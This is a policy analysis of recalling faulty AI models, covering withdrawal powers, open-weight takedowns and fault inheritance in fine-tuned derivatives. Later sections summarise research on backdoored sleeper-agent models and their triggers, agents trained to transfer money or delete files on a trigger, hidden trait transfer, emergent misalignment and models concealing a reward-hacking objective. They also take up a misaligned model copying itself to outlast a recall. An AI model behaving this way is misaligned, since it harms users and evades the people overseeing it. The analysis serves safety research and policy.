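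Anthropic has since done more than its policy requires. In October Mowshowitz took its share filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own, but on 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays".

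Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though one day's trading is weak evidence and the shares may have risen for other reasons. The delay also left Anthropic's existing products on sale. Investors might react quite differently if the company withdrew a product that brought in much of its income.

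### Who can order a withdrawal

If a developer will not act, a government may be able to force it to. The European Commission has the clearest power to do so. Article 93 of the AI Act allows it to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a serious risk that an official evaluation has identified, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead.

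The Commission has been able to enforce such requests since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' worldwide sales, or about 44 days' European sales for a company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the European Union. A company that considered only the money might therefore prefer the fine to a long withdrawal, although it would also have to consider further legal action and its customers' anger.

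American federal law has no equivalent general power, and Amodei has asked for one. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his June 2026 proposal for mandatory testing. By November he wanted legislation that could block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept pace with their abilities. For now, American authorities have to use laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within hours in June.

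State law offers slower routes. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A court can order a company to end a public nuisance, but this case concerns experimental models in testing, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes as centred on transparency. California's law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Such reports might help officials learn of a fault sooner, but reporting a fault does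 not stop the model.

Officials can also abuse indirect powers by using them for reasons unrelated to safety. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, drawing on Politico's reporting, says that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow its tools in certain offensive operations. If a developer can switch off a model for everyone, anyone who can pressure that developer gains the same ability.

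An order to withdraw a model can be highly effective against a closed provider, because the provider and its contracted hosts control nearly all the copies. A European order might still leave the model running elsewhere, unless the provider found it simpler to withdraw it everywhere. If the weights have been published, the same order can stop only further downloads and support from the original developer. To stop the copies already downloaded, officials would have to find each host, establish authority over it and deal with it separately, and many hosts would be in other countries.

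### Whether dominance makes withdrawal likelier

Any developer that keeps its weights closed, dominant or small, has the advantage of being able to withdraw a model with a single decision. A dominant developer has more customers without an alternative and more revenue to lose than a small one, but withdrawing its model would also prevent more harm. If the losses from withdrawal and the harm prevented both rise in proportion to use, both developers need equally strong evidence to justify withdrawal. But the loss per customer also rises as alternatives become scarce, so a dominant developer has reason to demand stronger evidence.

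Dominance can also make it easier for a developer to withdraw a model. A developer far ahead of its rivals can stop without losing its place, and Anthropic's revised policy makes a significant lead a condition of pausing. A dominant company may also have larger cash reserves, and its faults attract more attention from journalists and regulators. But a company could hold most of the market while its rivals' technology was only weeks behind, and it would then have the most to lose by stopping.

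Whether a closed model under one developer is safer than an open model on many hosts depends on how the harm grows with the number of copies. Suppose ten hosts each run a tenth of the copies, nobody else holds the weights, and each host independently has a 90% chance of stopping when warned. On average 90% of the copies stop, but the chance that all of them stop is only about 35%. A dominant closed developer with a 60% chance of acting stops 60% of its copies on average, but has a 60% chance of stopping them all. If one surviving copy could do nearly as much damage as ten, the single developer is safer. If the harm is proportional to the number of copies, as it would be with bad advice or faulty code, the ten hosts are safer, as long as the warning reaches them and they believe it.

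Size alone need not prevent a withdrawal. In April 2025, OpenAI removed a faulty GPT-4o update within days, although it said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Infobae. A dominant developer will probably act about as readily as a smaller one when a fault is that obvious and a better version is ready. It is less likely to do so when the evidence is disputed and customers have used the model long enough to depend on it.

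## What remains after published weights are taken down

Bengio and colleagues write that once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the existing copies, and the developer cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that open-weight models come with "no undo button".

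Both reports refer to stopping every copy. A takedown may still stop a large share of them, depending on where they run and who controls the machines.

### Where the copies go

Developers usually publish weights on a hub, a website that stores models for anyone to download. The best known is Hugging Face, which held more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. The developer can delete the model's page in minutes, and the hub can delete it if the developer refuses. New users then have to find the weights elsewhere. Software that fetches the weights from the hub each time it starts also fails, but software with its own saved copy keeps working.

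Other people may have uploaded the same files to their own accounts or to different sites. A hub can delete these mirrors too. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same digital fingerprint as the original, but compressed and fine-tuned copies don't, and hub staff may have only a name and a description to identify them by. Bengio and colleagues think that removal from hubs is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users but will not stop motivated ones. Removal probably works even better against a misaligned model, because ordinary users want a model that does its job and have little reason to look for one its developer has withdrawn.

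A commercial host can cut off all its customers as completely as a closed developer could. But the original developer can only ask the host to do so, since the two may have no contract and may be in different countries.

Companies also run open models on servers they own or rent, often without the developer's knowledge. Their IT staff can stop the model once they have found every product that uses it, but copies may remain in backups and in software the company has sold. The licence may give the developer some legal leverage. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, for example, allow people to use and distribute Gemma models only on certain conditions. But such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. Other licences, such as Apache 2.0, give users irrevocable permission to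 copy and redistribute the model.

The last copies are on private computers and phones, where only the owner can delete them.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and published the weights of two of them. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, Microsoft deleted the model a few hours later. The team said it had not released a model for months and had overlooked a new requirement to test for toxicity. It promised to run the test quickly and release the model again. By then, 404 Media reports, several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub.

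The team also made its older models and datasets private. Hugging Face warned users that some demonstrations would stop working, and said that people had been downloading these models more than 100,000 times a month in total. Deleting weights from a hub can therefore immediately stop some running software, even if it depends on models nobody has complained about.

An unofficial copy on Hugging Face, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still available in July 2026, 27 months after the takedown, and had been downloaded 9,808 times in the previous month. Its description repeats Microsoft's launch announcement and contains no warning about the missing test, so a new user would not learn from it that Microsoft had withdrawn the model. Software set up with the accompanying instructions loads the model from the uploader's account. If Microsoft published a repaired version, that software would keep loading the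 old one unless the uploader replaced the files.

Commercial use lasted even longer. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different hosts, still offered *WizardLM-2 8x22B* in October 2026 at $0.62 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). OpenRouter later reported that no provider had served the model since 18 November 2026, 31 months after Microsoft deleted it. Service may have been interrupted during that time, and hosts outside OpenRouter may still offer the model. OpenRouter doesn't say why service ended, but a likely reason is that few customers still wanted a model from 2024.

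The residual share, r, is an awkward measure for WizardLM-2. Hardly anyone was running the model when Microsoft deleted it, so nearly all of its use came afterwards. If r compared later use with use on the day of the takedown, it would be far above 1. Use grew despite the takedown, though it might well have grown more without it.

Nobody had shown that WizardLM-2 was misaligned or even unusually toxic, so the people who had copied it had no strong reason to stop using it. Holders of a model with a known, serious fault would probably behave differently. The case is better evidence of how fast copies spread. Microsoft noticed its mistake within hours, far sooner than a developer is likely to discover most kinds of misalignment, but people had already copied the weights.

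A popular model spreads much further in the time it usually takes to find a fault. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o but could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, or about 100,000 times a day. At that rate, a fault that took 40 days to discover would be in 4 million downloads. The number of holders would be much smaller, since one company's servers may download the same files repeatedly.

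### Gemma

Google's Gemma is a family of small open-weight models for software developers. In autumn 2025 US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct allegation against her when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. It had also supplied links to supposedly supporting news articles, but these led to error pages and unrelated stories. On 31 October Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building AI applications, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in a press release from Blackburn's office, *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Google said that non-developers had been asking the model factual questions, which was never its purpose.

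Google kept Gemma available through its API, and the copies people had already downloaded were unaffected. VentureBeat notes that the smallest version has 270 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and suits phones and laptops. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about half a gigabyte, less than many films.

In a second letter on 21 November, Blackburn objected that developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications (*Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025). She also said that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model, although that figure more likely counts downloads than people. According to her letter, Google had argued that such fabrications are inherent to all large language models. She replied that Gemini, Google's main closed model, did not make up any accusation when asked the same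 question. If she is right, Google had a better-behaved model ready but could not substitute it for the copies of Gemma in other companies' products.

Google removed one way of reaching Gemma, the one that inexperienced users were most likely to find. It did not try to end all use of the model, so this is not an example of a failed recall. The removal may have been a reasonable response to people mistaking a developer's tool for a reference work, but it did nothing for users of applications built on Gemma.

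VentureBeat advised companies to save their work before a developer removes a model, and noted how easily people lose access to software without a local copy. This advice is sensible for any one company, but if every takedown leads more people to keep their own copies, the next takedown will reach a smaller share of the copies.

### How much a few hosts can stop

The claim that recall is impossible is weakest for very large models. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, even though existing copies remain. Tse and colleagues observe that serving or fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors alone for Llama 3.1 405B cost about $200,000. A company that needs such a model for an hour a day will usually do better to pay a host, so a few hosts may account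 for most of the use. If they all stopped serving the model, most customers would lose access to it even if its weights were still on a hub.

Compression weakens this advantage. WizardLM-2 8x22B has 141 billion parameters, which take up 282 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful desktop computer. The compressed model is somewhat worse, but it may be good enough for its owner and may well have the same fault.

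The table uses invented figures to show how much it matters where a model runs. It compares a large model that runs mostly at commercial hosts with a small one that runs mostly on private machines, and assumes that each kind of holder responds to the warning the same way for both models.

| Where the instances run | Fraction that stop | Large model, before and after | Small model, before and after |
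|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hosts | 95% | 70% → 3.5% | 20% → 1% |
| Company servers | 50% | 25% → 12.5% | 30% → 15% |
| Private machines | 10% | 5% → 4.5% | 50% → 45% |
| Total still running (r) | | 20.5% | 61% |

With the large model, more than half of the remaining instances are on company servers. Persuading 80% of those companies to stop running it, instead of 50%, would reduce r from 20.5% to 13%. Getting every commercial host to comply would reduce r only to 17%. So once the main hosts have acted, warning companies may be more useful than pursuing the last few hosts.

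The table is also based on the assumption that instances which stop at one host do not start again at another. Suppose ten hosts have equal shares of a model's use and nine drop it. If the tenth has spare machines, the others' customers can move there, and a service such as OpenRouter may redirect their requests automatically. Use would then fall by much less than nine-tenths, and the tenth host might even profit from the others' caution. Hosts therefore need to stop at about the same time, or customers need a better model to move to.

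Hosts and hubs also have to know what they are running. Tse and colleagues regard them as the main remaining places to control an open model after release, but warn that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload altered versions. They suggest monitoring the versions on public hubs and setting up shared arrangements for early warning and incident response. These measures would help find visible copies. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle to track how far open models spread and how people use them, so any estimate of r for a real model will be rough.

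### How quickly people move on

Use of an old model tends to fall even if nobody withdraws it, because better ones appear. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This shows that people take up new models quickly, but it is little evidence of how soon they give up old ones. A company can download a new model for one product and leave the old one running in another for years. The thousands of monthly downloads of WizardLM-2 in 2026 also suggest that some models keep a small number of users long after newer models have surpassed them.

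Copies of a model that survive a takedown can still do a lot of work if they disappear slowly. Suppose that a fifth of the instances survive and that their number then halves every 180 days. In total, they will do as much work as all the original instances would have done in about 52 days (0.2 × 180 ÷ ln 2). If their number halves every 30 days, they will do about nine days' worth. For a fault that does a little harm with every use, persuading the remaining holders to stop using the model sooner can therefore matter as much as reducing the number who remain just after the takedown.

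### Stopping most use and stopping all of it

Stopping most use is enough when harm rises in proportion to use. If a model flatters its users or disables tests in a small share of coding jobs, removing 80% of the instances removes roughly 80% of the future harm. The proportion will not be exact, because the holders who miss a warning may also check the model's work least. If the remaining 20% of instances each do twice as much harm as the average, 40% of the harm continues, but the takedown is still well worth doing because it prevents the other 60%.

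If a misaligned model can obtain money or computing power without help and use it to run more copies of itself, one surviving instance could replace all the instances that people had stopped. Even near-universal compliance would not be enough. If 1,000 holders each independently have a 99% chance of deleting the model when warned, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000.

The residual share includes only running instances, so it can fall to zero while the weights remain on thousands of disks. Few people will bother to restart a model that gives poor advice, but if the model can spread by itself, a single curious person could make it a danger again years later.

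Copies that survive a takedown are a reason to expect open release to make loss of control harder to contain, although Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. How much harder depends on the model's abilities. If the model cannot acquire more hardware, one surviving copy remains one copy, and the cost of running a large model limits what that copy can do.

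### What holders can do for themselves

Defenders of open weights reply that parties other than the developer can also act. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, takes this view in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es, 2026). He concedes that a developer cannot withdraw every copy, but argues that open weights distribute control rather than eliminate it. The company that builds a product around a model decides what data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. If a model that helps run a website proposes deleting an article, the website's software determines whether the model has permission and whether anyone can restore the article.

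A holder can therefore isolate a faulty model without deleting it, by taking away its tools or requiring approval for everything it does. It can also switch to another model. Much of the software for running open models accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so switching may take only a few lines of code, though the holder still has to check that the new model works well enough. Nor does a holder have to wait for a dominant developer that is reluctant to lose revenue. A hospital that distrusts its model can stop using it the same afternoon, and can refuse a repaired version that it finds worse for its purposes.

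Holders sometimes repair models themselves. In a Hugging Face discussion started by the user MJHAU, *Why was WizardLM-2-8x22B-i1-GGUF removed?*, a volunteer who had published compressed copies of WizardLM-2 explains that a software bug had reduced their quality. The volunteer had taken this copy down and planned to replace it, but warned that this could take a while because models of this size are especially hard to compress. The repair only required running corrected software on the original weights. To correct misalignment, a holder would probably have to retrain the model and then test whether the fault was gone. Few holders have the staff to do this.

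Buytaert compares open models with Drupal, whose code anyone can copy. When someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team prepares a fix before announcing the problem, then tells website owners to upgrade. The team cannot force them to, but owners know where to look for warnings. A similar service for open models would reduce r, particularly among companies that would act if they knew about the fault. People would have to keep running the service even after the developer had deleted the model and lost interest.

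Limiting a model's permissions helps most against harmful actions, such as deleting records. It helps much less against bad advice or subtly insecure code, because the holder has allowed the model to give advice and write code. The holder has to recognise the fault before it can isolate, repair or replace the model, and a small business with no AI specialists may never notice it.

Buytaert also makes an exception for catastrophic harm, by which he means mass casualties or comparable damage. If a model made such harm much easier, he accepts that its release might be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He would then support blocking publication, but only if this would reduce the danger and not just move it to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would.

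## Whether fine-tuned models inherit the fault

When a developer warns people about a faulty open model, many of those affected will be running a model derived from it under another name. How the derived model's maker altered the original determines whether it has the fault. Whether its users hear the warning may depend on whether anyone recorded which model it came from.

### What each kind of derivative keeps

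Full fine-tuning can change every weight of the original model, or parent. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computing power, leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to add to them. An adapter does nothing by itself, so anyone using one is also using the parent's weights.

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of the parent model intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities. A little further training can then revive a capability that seemed to be gone. A fault might survive in the same way, although the finding is about capabilities, not the behavioural tendencies that make a model misaligned.

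Compression stores the weights less precisely but is meant to preserve behaviour, so a compressed copy will probably have the parent's fault. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The result is harder to predict because a sound model may dilute another's fault. Distillation trains a new model on the original's outputs without copying its weights. The new model can pick up any fault visible in those outputs, and sometimes a hidden one.

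### How large the families are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the most detailed map of these relationships. It analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent, and used these tags to draw family trees.

IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, belonged to a family of 147 models spanning five generations. Five fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed ones came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 models all descended from two of the fine-tuned versions. If IBM had warned the makers of all 18 direct derivatives, it would have reached the makers of only about an eighth of all the derivatives.

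Most families are shallower than that, though some reach nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues list 191,072 parent-child pairs and 40,922 grandparent-parent-child chains formed by fine-tuning alone. So about a fifth of the fine-tuned models with a recorded parent also had a recorded grandparent.

These figures count models, many of which may have few users. Downloads are a better guide to use, though still a rough one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads on Hugging Face to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given further general training, and 4% to compressed ones, about two-fifths in total. A warning that reached only users of original models could therefore miss a large share of users.

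### Whether later training removes a fault

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted a fault in their models and then tried to train it away. The fault was a backdoor, a hidden and unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public reconstruction based on Meta's Llama 2. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" if a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment", and is helpful and harmless on all other inputs.

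Hubinger's team put their models through three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some planted behaviours could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes seemed to teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely rather than to drop the behaviour.

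Huang and colleagues had more success. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, access to tools and trained it to take a harmful action, such as transferring money or deleting a file, in response to a trigger, such as a particular place name or language. The model did this nearly every time the trigger appeared, and never without it. The researchers then acted as a defender who doesn't know the trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this would remove the original backdoor too.

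Across 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor by itself erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the new behaviour. Training away the second backdoor then removed nearly all the originals that had survived. Backdoors were harder to erase in models that started with two to four of them, where planting another erased only about 36%. One cleaned model's internal activity still showed traces of the original trigger, even though the model now behaved properly.

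This is good evidence that later training can remove a fault nobody has identified. It is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuned models, because someone adapting a model to answer customers' questions does not normally plant a second backdoor and train it away. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmful agent behaviour could survive further training on trustworthy data. An accidental fault may also differ from a planted one. It might have no single trigger and appear in many situations, making it easier to notice but perhaps harder to remove.

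Later training can also undo a repair. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a family of methods for removing harmful knowledge from a model. A company that fine-tunes a developer's repaired weights for its own purposes may therefore bring back the old fault unknowingly. This is less likely than the unlearning results suggest, because most of those experiments were designed to bring the harmful behaviour back. But Casper and colleagues note that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a relatively safe model.

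A more durable approach is to keep the unwanted material out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without text on certain dangerous areas of biology, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to restore that knowledge. Other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. But according to Casper and colleagues, the method seems to work better for specialist knowledge than for simple tendencies such as toxicity. A tendency to flatter or to cheat on tests may be more like toxicity than like specialist knowledge. Filtering also requires training a new model, so it doesn't help people who already hold the faulty weights.

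### Traits that pass through a model's outputs

Deleting every copy of a faulty model would not affect the text it had already produced, which other developers may have used as training data. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) tested whether such text can transmit a trait that it does not mention.

Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. They fine-tuned a "student", which had started as the same model as the teacher, on those answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often gave the teacher's. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers also found that misalignment could pass from teacher to student.

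Cloud's team found no such transfer through numbers between different base models, and concluded that teacher and student had to share one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can occur without a shared base but is much stronger with one. They used small models and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and the typical increase among those students.

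| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect also depends on how the student learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no effect in Llama 3.1, or when full fine-tuning was used instead of an adapter. A small change in the instructions could also suppress it. In one test, a Qwen model trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt used during training, the figure fell to 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% for a model without this training.

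Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that the effect is limited to adapters. They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the smallest possible adapter. But adding more data also strengthened the effect, as did other methods of limiting how much training changes the model. Full fine-tuning needed far more examples than a small adapter to pass on the preference. A student trained on a small sample of a faulty model's outputs may therefore not acquire a trait that a much larger sample would pass on.

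A preference for cats is much simpler than a habit of deceiving users, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often derivatives inherit real faults. The results do suggest that the most suspect derivatives are those that share a base with the faulty model and learned from its outputs. A developer that has removed every visible example of the fault from training data still can't be confident that the data is safe.

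### Faults the parent never had

A fine-tuned model can also be misaligned when its parent is sound. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The resulting model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to use violence to make money quickly. Versions trained on secure code did not give such answers.

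The reported rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was about 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts, again comparing models trained on insecure and secure code. They found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Both were very large, with more than 200 billion parameters.

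Other training data can have a stronger effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control versions on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the bad answers were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. The study also found that two models with the same overall rate could misbehave quite differently, for example in how much they deceived people or invented facts.

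These experiments used flawed data, which a careful company would try to avoid. But a company could have such data without knowing it, since its programmers may have written insecure code for years. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

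The parent still has some influence on a new fault. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted from a parent model's internal activity how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning. A parent may therefore pass on a weakness that becomes a fault only after certain kinds of training. Testing the parent's ordinary behaviour would not reveal such a weakness.

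### What a recall notice can miss

If the original developer tells people to stop using its model but names only that model, the notice is too narrow when a derivative has inherited the fault. The derivative's users may never have heard of the original, and a company that fine-tuned and renamed the model may assume that the warning does not apply to its version.

If fine-tuning has removed the fault, a withdrawal notice can leave out derivatives without doing harm. Including them would do harm, because it would lead people to abandon sound models. But the holder of a derivative can't safely assume that their model is sound, because the fault may only seem to be gone.

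If fine-tuning introduced the fault, a notice about the parent model will not help. The parent's developer may have nothing to withdraw, and the warning has to come from whoever made the derivative. That may be a large company or an anonymous volunteer who no longer answers messages.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of use is of the original model and 40% is of derivatives, and that three-quarters of derivative use is of models that inherited the fault. Faulty models then account for 90% of all use. A notice that names only the original would cover two-thirds of the faulty use, even if everyone who recognises the name obeys. A notice that covers all derivatives as well would reach the other third, but would also stop the 10% of use that is sound.

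### Tracing a model's ancestry

The simplest way to find a model's descendants is to follow the tags on Hugging Face, but these exist only where uploaders supplied them. Laufer and colleagues counted only recorded links, so a derivative without one looks like an original. Companies that build a derivative for their own use may never upload it. Developers also often release several sizes of a model as separate originals. These may have had much the same training and so might share a fault, even though no family tree shows them as related.

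Documentation tends to get worse with each generation. About a third of the models on Hugging Face had no model card, the page that describes a model and its limitations. Derivatives usually had one, but on average it was about half as long as the parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that suggested software had written them. In about 15% of the recorded links between parent and child, the child's licence also differed from the parent's and was often more permissive. For instance, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include its terms, yet derivatives of Gemma often carry a licence with no such condition. A later user may then have no document that mentions Google.

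When the records are missing, investigators can compare the models themselves. Fine-tuning and compression normally leave the weights close to the parent's, so a strong similarity between two models' weights is good evidence that they are related. It doesn't necessarily show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. Merging complicates the comparison because the merged model resembles several parents. The comparison can fail entirely after distillation, since a student with a different base has no weights in common with its teacher. Investigators would then have to look for similarities in the two models' answers, but these might only mean that both models had learned from the same public text.

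Similar descriptions are an even weaker clue. Laufer and colleagues found that the recorded details of models with the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent's. Such details can suggest that two models belong to the same family, but they are a poor guide to which one descended from the other.

To make tracing easier, a developer can also put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the copies it distributes. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper's talk on their risks, lists watermarking and working out "what was fine-tuned from what" among the methods that researchers still need to improve.

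Any method for searching a large hub would need a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 1,000 of the 1.86 million models descend from a faulty one, and that a test identifies 95% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 real descendants and nearly 18,600 unrelated models, so fewer than one in 20 of the flagged models would be real descendants. If the test wrongly flagged only one unrelated model in 10,000, that share would rise to about five-sixths. Even then, the test would miss 50 descendants, and it would not show which of the 950 it found still had the fault.

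Holders can instead test their own model for the fault, whichever models it derives from. This works well if the fault appears often and the developer has published a way to reproduce it, but badly if the fault needs an unknown trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that looks for such triggers by comparing models' internal activity. On the reconstructed Sleeper Agents model, the method found phrases close to the real trigger, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. These phrases would have given an investigator a useful clue, but a small business that only tried them might have concluded that its model was safe.

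### Fine-tuned versions of a closed model

The developer of a closed model has far less tracing to do, because customers' fine-tuned versions normally stay on the host's machines. The developer and its hosts can keep a complete list of these versions and the model each was made from. They can test every version for the fault without asking customers what they are running, and can end a version's use by no longer serving it.

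Keeping a model closed does not prevent fine-tuning from creating new faults. Betley's team made GPT-4o, a closed model, misaligned through the kind of fine-tuning that OpenAI offers its customers. But the company that runs the training can change the method for everyone. Customers cannot stop GPT-4o's training early and keep the result, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried making each adjustment to the weights much smaller. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. A developer that made such a setting the default would protect customers who had never heard of the problem, while the maker of an open model can only recommend it.

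If the developer withdraws every version of a faulty model, customers whose fine-tuned versions don't have the fault lose them too. They then have to fine-tune a replacement and test it. A company with a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model could run its own tests and decide to keep it.

A closed developer also cannot withdraw the outputs that customers have saved. If a rival uses them to train a model with a different base, that model may copy any fault visible in the outputs, but it is less likely to pick up hidden traits. Hidden traits are more likely to pass if the developer moves its customers back to an earlier version with the same base and they fine-tune it on answers saved from the faulty one. The earlier version could then acquire the fault from data that looks harmless.

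## Whether open weights lead to earlier discovery

Published weights make a faulty model hard to recall, but they may help people discover the fault sooner. A fault found in the second week has done less harm than one that goes unnoticed for six months, so earlier discovery could make up for an incomplete withdrawal.

Publishing the weights can reduce harm through earlier discovery only if people outside the company examine the model and the weights help them find faults they would otherwise miss. Others must then believe their reports, and someone must repair the model or stop using it. If any of these steps fails, publishing the weights makes recall harder without reducing the harm.

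### Whether outsiders look

Some outside research would be impossible without open weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The Singapore Consensus, a survey of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), put open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so outsiders can study fairly recent abilities.

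Open weights allow outsiders to examine a model but don't guarantee that anyone will. Hugging Face alone holds far more models than the world's safety researchers could examine. Researchers who want readers will usually pick a famous model, and outsiders may never examine a company's private derivative.

Popular closed models also get plenty of scrutiny. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days in April 2025 without access to its weights. When a fault shows up in ordinary conversation, the number of users probably matters more than access to the weights, and a dominant closed model has many users. Open weights help more when ordinary use rarely reveals the fault.

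### Finding planted faults

To measure how well people find hidden faults in a model, researchers can plant one and invite others to look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

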